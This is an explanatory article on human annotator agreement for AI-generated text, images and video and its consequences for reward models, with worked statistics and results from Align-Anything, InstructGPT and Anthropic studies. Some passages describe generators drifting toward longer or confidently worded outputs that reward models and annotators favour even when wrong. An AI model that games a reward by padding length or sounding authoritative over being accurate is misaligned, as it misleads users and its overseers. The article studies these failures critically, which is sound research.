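# How reliably people judge AI-generated text, images and video, and what this means for reward models

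## How human judgements become a reward and how agreement is measured

Generative AI models produce text, images or video from a written request, called a prompt. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or an attractive picture, so developers train these models partly on human judgement. They show people samples of a model's output, ask which ones are better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people chose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Makers of image generators use it too. Midjourney, for example, offers several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such companies train on which picture the user selected.

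Annotators, the people who do the judging, often disagree. How often depends on who they are, what they are comparing, how the question is worded, and perhaps the modality (text, image or video). Their disagreements end up in the training data.

### From a choice to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides an early and unusually well-documented example of the whole procedure. An annotator read a Reddit post and two summaries, then picked the better summary. The prompt, the two outputs and the label make a preference pair, and the OpenAI team collected 64,832 of them.

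Next the team trained a reward model. They took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the chosen summary a higher number than the rejected one. The last step was to train the generator itself: it writes a summary, the reward model scores the summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the generator towards whatever scores well. The team also subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator, because a reward model is a poor guide to text unlike anything in its training data. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. A conventionally trained model ten times the size managed 43%. (There is also a cheaper way to use a reward model, with no further training: generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score.)

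The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. If outputs $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training consists of adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

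$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the model scores the preferred output 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if 1 point lower.

If 73% of a large group of annotators prefer the same output in a pair, the best-fitting score difference is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or almost exactly 1. If they split evenly, the difference is 0. Disagreement among annotators therefore has the same effect on the scores as similar quality between the outputs, so the scores alone can't be used to distinguish the two.

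*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only score differences matter, and the labels don't reveal which annotator gave them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes how annotators could behave for the formula to hold. Every output has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each output and picks the output with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, the formula would hold. This account assumes that all the randomness comes from which annotator is judging, and that the biases have the same spread for every prompt and output. The assumption of equal spread is awkward for a single reward model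 that scores text, images and video together.

Sun and colleagues also point out that a reward model can be useful without getting the probabilities right, since choosing the better output requires only the correct order. But preference data are sparse compared with the results of a sports league, where each team plays many matches. A typical output appears in one comparison, which usually has one label. If that label is wrong, only labels on similar outputs can correct it.

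### Forms of feedback, and what the medium does to them

Pairwise choice is the most common form of feedback, often with a scale for how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Most teams then keep only the direction of the preference, not its strength. Meta used the strength in training Llama 2, by requiring a larger score difference where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides some newer evidence for keeping the strength. Reward models trained on graded answers became better calibrated and made less confident predictions on subtle pairs.

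Ranking extends the choice to several outputs at once. Ranking four outputs yields six preference pairs and takes less work than six separate comparisons, but the pairs are not independent, because misjudging one output can make up to three of them wrong.

A rating puts a single output on a scale, say from 1 to 5, but one annotator's 4 is another's 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how much this reduces agreement by having the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them and by choosing between pairs. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no consensus to 1 for identical rankings. Pairwise choices gave 0.795 and ratings 0.697. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but the gap remained in control runs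 with equal numbers of judgements. Ratings do provide a fixed scale, which comparisons lack. Pairwise choices can show that one painting is better than another, but not whether either is any good.

Annotators can also write a critique or mark specific faults, such as a false sentence or a malformed hand. Both methods give more information per item than a bare choice, but they make agreement harder to define, since two people can object to the same hand and draw different outlines around it. Machine translation researchers have long used error marking, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested it against side-by-side comparison, on the theory that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they assess each alone. Zhao and colleagues report that annotators in translation research agreed more when they judged translations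 side by side. Breaking the question up can also increase agreement. In an experiment with 200 pairs of creative texts, *DMoERM* (2024) found that annotators agreed more on the overall winner if they had first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic.

The medium limits all of these methods. An annotator has to read a whole text and may have to check its facts, so long answers are slow to compare and tempting to skim. Images are quick to rank because an annotator can take one in at a glance and four fit on one screen, but someone who only glances may miss a sixth finger. An annotator has to watch a video in full. Nobody can watch two closely at the same time, so the annotator either splits attention or compares the second video with a memory of the first. To mark a fault in a video, the annotator has to give a time as well as a place.

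Video also has to be judged on qualities that still pictures lack. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ask one question about flicker and consistency over time and another about whether movement looks natural. They also surveyed 89 papers on video generation. Nearly 70% of those that used human evaluation relied on comparisons, while seventeen papers had annotators score videos on three-point or five-point scales.

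### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to misread, because two people pressing buttons at random will also agree some of the time. Suppose two annotators each judge the same 200 pairs, choosing the left or the right output:

| | Annotator 2: left | Annotator 2: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
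| Annotator 1: left | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Annotator 1: right | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 146 pairs out of 200, or 73%. But each chose left half the time, so by luck alone they would both choose left on a quarter of the pairs and both choose right on another quarter, which makes 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

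$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

The annotators achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. When annotators choose each of two options equally often, kappa equals $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. Choices between the left and right outputs stay roughly balanced as long as the software randomises which output appears on which side.

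When most items get the same label, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) ran two automatic classifiers over 7,795 questions to flag the controversial ones. The classifiers agreed on 87% of the questions, but kappa was 0.09. One flagged about 1% of the questions and the other about 13%, so two classifiers flagging at random at those rates would have agreed 86% of the time. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a milder case with model judges (AI models prompted to do an annotator's job). The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to their sources, but kappa was lower there than on the other questions because 86% of the answers fell into a single category.

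Cohen's kappa handles exactly two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups: for each item, take the share of all possible pairs of annotators who agree, average over items, and correct for chance using the overall frequency of each label. Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the other side,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would remain after shuffling all the labels among the items. For the table above it also comes to 0.46. Alpha copes with missing labels, which is why Kraus and Kroll recommend it when annotators see different subsets of the items. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that "much better" against "slightly better" counts for less than "much better" against "much worse".

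The number of possible answers also affects how often people agree by chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options, and all three agreed on 39% of the items. This isn't directly comparable with the 73% in the worked example, because unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two, and random choice among four options would produce it only 6.25% of the time. Exactly two of the three agreed on another 53% of the items, so on average a pair of annotators agreed about 57% of the time. If the annotators used all four options equally often, kappa is about 0.42, close to the 0.46 in the worked example.

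Then there are ties. Suppose that 40 of the 200 pairs in the table are too close to call. Forced to choose, both annotators guess, and they agree on 20 of the 40 by luck and on 126 of the other 160. Here is what happens to the figures under different rules, with the annotators exactly as skilled as before:

| Treatment of the 40 close pairs | Pairs counted | Same answer | Percent agreement | Kappa |
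|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie option, both guess | 200 | 146 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Tie option, both use it on all 40 | 200 | 166 | 83% | 0.73 |
| Tie option, each uses it on a random half | 200 | 141 | 70.5% | 0.50 |
| Study leaves the 40 pairs out | 160 | 126 | 79% | 0.58 |

In the third row, percent agreement falls while kappa rises. A study that went further and dropped every pair on which its annotators disagreed would report 100% agreement. Such choices are common and often sensible. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, left out comparisons where either party was indifferent. But an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which choices were made.

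Ties also require a change to the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhang and colleagues use a 1967 extension by Rao and Kupper, in which the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+\theta p_j)$, where $p = e^r$ and $\theta \ge 1$. The remaining probability goes to a tie. With equal scores and $\theta = 1.5$, each side wins 40% of the time and 20% of comparisons end in a tie.

The choice of pairs can affect agreement as much as any of these factors. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same trained generator. The same researchers, answering the same question, agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a sample from a weaker model with a human-written summary. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Hard pairs also hide differences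 between annotators. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), when most comparisons are close calls, the labels of a careful annotator and a careless one look statistically similar, and it takes a large audit to tell them apart.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Someone training a reward model mostly wants to know how many of the labels are wrong. Agreement gives an answer if one is willing to assume that every pair has a correct label and that two annotators each find it with probability $q$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

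$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Expanding this gives $2a - 1 = (2q-1)^2$, and therefore

$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 73% implies an accuracy of about 84%, or 16% label noise. Agreement of 50% implies pure guessing, but accuracy rises steeply from there, and agreement of 55% already implies an accuracy of 66%.

The summarisation data allow a rough check. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with the researchers at the same rate on a shared subset, which implies that each group was right about 83% of the time. A majority vote of three such annotators should be right about 92% of the time and match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

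Still, $q$ is best read as a ceiling on average accuracy, because pairs differ in difficulty. If everyone judges half the pairs correctly and the other half are coin flips, agreement is 100% on the first half and 50% on the second, or 75% overall. The formula turns that into an accuracy of 85%, but the true figure is 75%. Varying difficulty always pushes the estimate up, because $2a-1$ is the average of $(2q-1)^2$ over the pairs, and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. Shared mistakes inflate the estimate further. If a confident tone misleads both annotators, they agree and are both wrong. Unequal skill lowers the estimate, though usually by less. Annotators who are right 95% and 70% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, which the formula converts to 80%, slightly below their real average of 82.5%.

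Under the same assumptions, keeping only the pairs on which two annotators agree would raise label accuracy from 84% to 96% but discard 27% of the data. The discarded pairs would be disproportionately the hard ones, from which a reward model may learn the most. Stiennon and colleagues tried two other filters, removing low-confidence labels and removing annotators with poor agreement, and neither helped. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the rest, but including them was still better than omitting them.

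### Error and taste

All of these calculations assume that there is a correct label. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale by how true this is. At one end are tasks like counting how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. At the other are tasks like identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs and can reasonably differ. Judgements of generated content fall all along this scale, from checking whether a picture contains the three dogs the prompt asked for to choosing the more beautiful of two pictures.

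The accuracy formula can still be applied to matters of taste, but its results lose their meaning. Suppose 84% of people firmly prefer one picture and 16% firmly prefer the other. Two people drawn at random agree 73% of the time, the same rate as if each had a 16% chance of choosing wrongly, so the formula gives 16% label noise. Yet nobody has made a mistake, and a majority vote would remove most of the minority's preferences from the training data. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead aims to estimate the share of the population that prefers each output. This is harder, because with five annotators and a true share of 84%, the standard error is 16 percentage points.

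In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices identify only the average preference, so collecting more of them will not reveal why people are evenly split. They might all be guessing, two groups might hold firm, opposite opinions, or everybody might have called the pair a tie if the form had allowed it. Guessing calls for more labels, opposing groups may call for separate models for different users, and an unrecorded tie calls for leaving the pair alone.

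Two cheap additions to the survey separate these cases. A tie option exposes the hidden ties. Asking the same annotator the same question twice exposes taste, because people who guess will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict others, while people with firm opinions will not. In the notation of Saravanan and colleagues,

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different annotators disagree, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator gives different answers to the same question, and $\tau$ measures lasting differences between people. If different annotators disagree on a pair 27% of the time and the same annotator reverses 10% of the time, 17 of the 27 points are taste. The result rests on proofs and synthetic data, and it requires the two answers to be independent, so an annotator who simply remembers the earlier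 answer will look more opinionated than they are.

### Averaging annotators, and what averaging leaves in place

Random error shrinks when several people judge the same item. For numerical scores, reliability has a standard definition: the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to error. If a single annotator's scores have reliability $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ annotators:

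$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

A single-annotator reliability of 0.3 is poor. Averaging five such annotators raises it to $1.5/2.2$, or about 0.68, and reaching 0.8 takes ten. If the single-annotator reliability is 0.6, averaging five gives 0.88. Published figures may describe either the single annotator or the average, so a dataset with a reported reliability of 0.68 may consist of individual scores that are mostly noise. This calculation assumes that annotators are equally good and that their errors are independent. Where they differ in taste, the average converges on the mean opinion of the people asked, which may not be the intended target.

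Averaging annotators' judgements does not remove an error they all share. Reliability, in the broad sense, is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same item match. Validity is how far they track the quality they are meant to measure. Judgements can be highly reliable but have little validity. Kraus and Kroll recount how a research team at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team concentrated on getting annotators to agree and succeeded, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

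In one RLHF project on summarisation, annotators gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, because the two groups were judging different things. In a later project, Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular checks of annotators against researchers. On one subset, annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The trained model still learned to write longer summaries, and at the largest model size, length accounted for about a third of its advantage over conventional training. Annotators may have been right to like the extra detail or may have mistaken length for quality, and their agreement rate would be the same either way.

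## One annotation scheme for text, images and video (Align-Anything)

Agreement rates from separate studies are a poor guide to how modality affects agreement, because the studies also differ in their annotators, questions, tie rules and choice of pairs. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses one annotation scheme for a single preference dataset of text, images, audio and video, and measures agreement on each type of task. The outputs came from models available in 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

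### Tasks, criteria and annotators

The Align-Anything dataset holds 200,000 preference items across eight tasks. In four tasks, a model turns a text prompt into text, an image, a video or an audio clip. In three more, it writes an answer to a question about an image, a video or an audio clip. In the last, it receives text and an image and produces both. The prompts come from 24 existing datasets and the outputs from 27 models.

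Three criteria apply everywhere. Prompt adherence is how closely the output follows the request, rule conformity is whether it respects logic and the laws of nature, and information richness is how thorough and detailed it is. Each modality adds criteria of its own:

| Output | Additional criteria | Total with the three shared ones |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Clarity | 4 |
| Image | Aesthetics | 4 |
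| Video | Aesthetics, temporal consistency, content coherence, natural motion | 7 |
| Audio | Aesthetics (sound quality), consistency over time | 5 |

Each output gets a score from 0 to 3 on every criterion, with a written justification. People and AI models shared this work, with GPT-4o helping on text and images and Gemini 1.5 Pro on video and audio. Ji and colleagues employed 45 annotators, a group they describe as lacking diversity. They do not report what share of the labels came from people.

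To check the labels, the team drew 100 pairs at random from each task and had ten annotators compare the two outputs in each pair. They did this with and without "language feedback", a written critique of each output with suggestions for improving it.

| Task | Agreement without critiques (%) | Agreement with critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text from text | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 74.1 ± 1.2 |
| Text about an image | 62.5 ± 7.3 | 70.5 ± 3.4 |
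| Text about a video | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 67.2 ± 1.8 |
| Text about an audio clip | 61.8 ± 6.9 | 68.6 ± 2.4 |
| Image | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 69.2 ± 2.2 |
| Text and image together | 62.7 ± 7.7 | 68.3 ± 2.1 |
| Video | 60.8 ± 4.6 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |
| Audio | 58.7 ± 5.8 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |

### What the agreement figures measure

The paper doesn't give a formula for agreement or define ±. Its results table lists the figures under the heading human preference agreement, which suggests agreement among the ten annotators. But the appendix describes what appears to be the same check, with 100 pairs per task and ten annotators, as a test of consistency between human and AI preferences. The figures could therefore be the rate at which annotators matched labels that GPT-4o or Gemini helped produce. In that case, some of the difference between images and video might come from differences between the two AI models.

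We can bound the sampling error without knowing what ± means. Suppose the figures measure agreement among annotators. Ten people who split five against five still agree in 20 of their 45 possible pairings, so agreement on any one pair of outputs lies between 44% and 100%. With 100 pairs per task, the standard error from the choice of pairs is then at most 2.8 percentage points for text and 2.6 for images. The 10-point gap between text and images is at least 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.4-point gap between images and video is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If the figures instead measure agreement with the dataset's labels, the bounds are looser, and even the gap between text and images might be only 1.5 standard errors.

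The published ± ranges show the same pattern. The text range, 71% to 75%, does not overlap with that of any of the seven other tasks. The image range, 57% to 70%, contains nearly all of the video range, 56% to 65%.

### Why the output medium cannot be the whole cause

Ji and colleagues conclude that agreement falls as multimodal information enters the task. This holds even when the outputs are text. Annotators agreed 62.5% of the time when comparing written answers about an image, slightly less than when comparing generated images, and 62.1% of the time when comparing written answers about videos. Both rates are about 11 points lower than for ordinary text, perhaps because checking an answer against a picture or a clip is harder than reading an answer on its own.

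The choice of pairs is another possible cause. The text outputs came from a wide range of models, from Alpaca-7B to Llama 2 70B, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. The answers about videos came from two models. The combined text-and-image outputs all came from one, Chameleon-7B, so annotators were comparing two samples from the same model. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement on such same-model pairs was about 15 points lower than on the easiest pairs, a difference as large as the whole spread between text and audio here. Without a breakdown by generator, we can't tell how much of the spread comes from the choice of pairs.

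The number of criteria seems to matter less. Text and images both have four criteria, but agreement is 10 points lower for images. Video has seven criteria, and agreement is almost the same as for images.

### The effect of written critiques

With critiques, agreement rose by 0.9 points on ordinary text and by 5 to 8 points on every other task. The gap between text and images fell by about half, from 10.0 points to 4.9, so a good part of that gap depends on the annotation procedure. Video gained less than images, and their ranges now meet only at 67%.

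The gains have at least two possible explanations. Writing down what is wrong with an output forces an annotator to look at it carefully, which would help most with outputs that people are tempted to judge at a glance. Alternatively, the critiques may have given annotators a common opinion to follow. AI models wrote some of the critiques in the dataset, and the paper doesn't specify whether annotators in the check wrote their own or read existing ones. People who have read the same critique will tend to agree even if it is wrong, so their judgements could become more reliable without becoming more valid. Having some annotators write critiques and others only read them would separate the two explanations.

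### Learning from language feedback

The critiques also serve as training data, in a method that Ji and colleagues call learning from language feedback. First they train a feedback model to critique an output, given its prompt. Then the generator produces an output, the feedback model critiques it, and the generator tries again with the suggestions added to its prompt. The original and revised outputs form a new preference pair. Ji and colleagues assume the revision is better and label it the winner, so people contribute the critiques that the feedback model learns from but don't compare the two outputs.

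That assumption is doubtful for images. On held-out prompts, a model judge preferred the images that Chameleon-7B revised with help from the feedback model over its original images 56.9% of the time. If the training pairs were similar, the judge would have reversed the label or called a tie in roughly four in ten of them. The feedback model still helped a lot, since revisions won only 33.4% of the time when Chameleon critiqued its own images without that model's training.

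The team then trained Chameleon-7B on ordinary preference pairs and, separately, on the same number of these synthetic pairs. They tried two training methods, PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, as in the procedure described earlier. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the generator directly to make it more likely to produce the preferred output in each pair.

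| Measure | Before training | DPO | DPO with synthetic pairs | PPO | PPO with synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (images) | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| HPS v2 (images) | 25.19 | 25.56 | 25.62 | 25.56 | 25.71 |
| InterleavedBench (text and images) | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.78 |

The synthetic pairs did better in all six comparisons, despite their doubtful labels. One reason may be that a revision differs from the original mainly in the ways the critique mentions, which makes the pair easier to learn from. The margins are small, though, and no person judged the results. ImageReward and HPS v2 are reward models trained on human choices between images, and InterleavedBench relies on GPT-4.

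Align-Anything's main claim is that learning from language feedback improved results 5.83 times as much as ordinary training, averaged over its benchmarks. Because this is an average of ratios, cases where ordinary training gained almost nothing can raise it a lot. On questions about videos, for example, DPO gained 0.02 points on a five-point scale with ordinary pairs and 0.28 with synthetic ones, a ratio of 14. On the two image measures, the ratios range from about 1.2 to 2.3.

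Align-Anything reports no training of video or audio generators, so it provides no evidence on whether critiques help in the two modalities where agreement was lowest. It also doesn't report how accurately its reward models predicted human choices. The closest result is for a model that judges something different, how well the parts of a mixed response (such as a text and its picture) fit together. After training on 5,000 preferences, this model agreed with annotators 66.4% of the time.

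### Other comparisons under one protocol

Six months before *Align Anything*, *GenAI-Bench* (2024) compared images and video on a much narrower question. Three annotators rated how well each output matched its description, from 1 ("does not match at all") to 5 ("matches exactly"). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for images and 0.70 for video. By comparison, 63% pairwise agreement with balanced choices corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26. Some of the difference must come from the question, since people are less likely to disagree about whether a picture contains three seagulls than about which picture is better overall. The designs also differ. *GenAI-Bench* ratings cover many prompts and ten generators, so they include obvious successes and failures, and that variety raises alpha. The more useful result is that annotators agreed almost as much on video as on images when the question was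 the same.

*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) let annotators declare a tie when comparing pairs of outputs across 15 combinations of input and output modality. On overall quality, they declared ties for 13% of image pairs, 20% of text pairs and 36.5% of video pairs. Without a tie option, so many close calls would probably lower agreement on video. But ties would not explain why images scored below text in *Align Anything*, because text had more ties than images in *Judge Anything*. The tie rates also depend on which generators the team paired. The annotators cross-checked each other's work, but the paper reports no agreement rate for each modality.

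*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, but it reports alpha only for all the tasks pooled (0.701). Three doctoral students labelled every pair, each time against a specific written criterion. The team also removed 15% of the items because the annotators could not reach a consensus. If video or audio had more items removed than text did, the finished benchmark would hide the difference in agreement.

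The more recent *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on 1,499 outputs. The model judge had a written marking scheme, which the annotators did not see. The model and the annotators agreed 70.8% of the time overall, with the lowest agreement for images (66.5%) and the highest for video (74.4%). These figures don't measure agreement among people, but they count against any general rule that video is the hardest medium to judge consistently.

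Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, ran the best-controlled experiment, which compared text with speech. They took 100 pairs of chatbot responses and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. They randomly assigned annotators to either read the responses or listen to them, and both groups rated each response from 1 to 100. This holds the content and difficulty of the pairs constant, which is impossible when one output is a paragraph and the other a picture. The reliability of a single annotator was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech, and the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging the ratings of about nine annotators raised reliability to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech.

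Yet the readers and the listeners, as groups, preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what coin flips would produce. Random error accounts for some of this. If both groups had the same underlying preferences and their average ratings had the reliabilities above, they should pick the same winner on up to about 78% of pairs, assuming normally distributed scores. The true maximum is probably lower, because the difference between two responses to one prompt is harder to measure than the overall quality of a response, but 53% is still far below it. The medium seems to have changed what people preferred while leaving their reliability about the same, which agreement rates alone would not have shown.

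When listeners preferred one response, their ratings of the two also differed by less, 28 points on average against 42 for readers. If a rule treats small rating differences as ties, a threshold set using text would therefore discard more of the listeners' real preferences.

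## Comparing written answers (InstructGPT and its successors)

Annotators in *Align Anything* agreed more often on ordinary text (73.2%) than on anything else. Projects that collected judgements of text alone report agreement rates from 55% to 84%, a wider range than *Align Anything* found across modalities. The length of the answers, the question and the choice of annotators all seem to affect agreement.

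### The first large collections

Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care to get consistent labels on summaries. New annotators judged a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers preferred and why. The team kept only people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a Reddit post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Even so, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest.

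One of the hard pairs summarized a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, and about her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but described her as having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The choice depends on how much accuracy is worth relative to coverage, so reading more carefully would not settle it.

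OpenAI's next project, InstructGPT, moved from summaries to whatever customers typed, including requests for stories, ideas and answers to questions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt, wrote replies to delicate requests, and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The team used 75% agreement with its own labels on flagging and ranking as a soft cut-off.

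The annotators then ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave up to 36 preference pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. The team solved this by putting every pair from a prompt into the same training step.

Screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that screening was useless, because the unscreened group may have had easier pairs to judge. They compared finished models, some much better than others.

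Anthropic supervised its annotators less closely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had annotators chat with a model on any subject and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions, annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose their regular annotators for the quality of their writing, without checking their agreement. When the researchers later judged about 320 pairs, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. They suspected this sample was harder than average, because their reward model also did several points worse on it.

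| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Annotators with researchers, on a subset | 77 ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Annotators with each other, in the training data | 72 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, customers' prompts | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, customers' prompts | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3 |
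| Bai and colleagues, conversations | Annotators with researchers | about 63 |

The gap between 77% and 63% is about as large as the gap between text and audio in *Align Anything*. The two projects differed in several ways. Annotators in the summarisation project compared summaries of about 35 words, using a written definition of quality and getting regular feedback. Anthropic's annotators compared chatbot replies on any subject, mostly by their own standards.

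The question annotators are asked can affect how often they agree. In an experiment in *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference covering both helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and they also agreed more with researchers. A single question about overall quality leaves each annotator to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and people weigh them differently.

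Reward models inherit these limits. The InstructGPT team divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6%. Annotators agree with one another about as often. An ideal reward model, one that always picked the majority's choice, would match an individual annotator's choice between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty.

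Anthropic's reward model gave accurate probabilities when trained on helpfulness labels alone, but slightly underconfident ones when trained on helpfulness and harmfulness labels together.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Annotators often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, though they could have checked a link with one click. The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test pair, which the researchers wrote by hand, a user asked how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other reply was a polished explanation that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and said a candidate needs 250. The reward models scored the polished reply much higher. The handwritten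 pair was unlike the training data, but training also pushes a generator toward unusual text that scores well.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether annotators notice errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models. One group of annotators checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and needless refusals. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less, although a user might never notice them but would notice a refusal immediately.

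The researchers also included outputs that answered a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A poor first impression seems to have affected their answers to every other question. Asking about separate qualities, as *Safe RLHF* did, may therefore measure the same overall opinion several times.

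In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of the outputs themselves, to estimate the true error rates. After leaving out refusals, they obtained these rates of factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Outputs with errors, according to annotators (%) | Outputs with errors, according to the researchers (%) |
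|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The annotators ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. Part of that gap may come from taking the most common answer among several annotators, which discards any error that only one of them notices. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and cautious outputs were shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

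Errors that everyone misses don't lower agreement between annotators. In the first experiment, agreement on factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. That was the lowest score for any kind of error, but Hosking and colleagues still class it as good.

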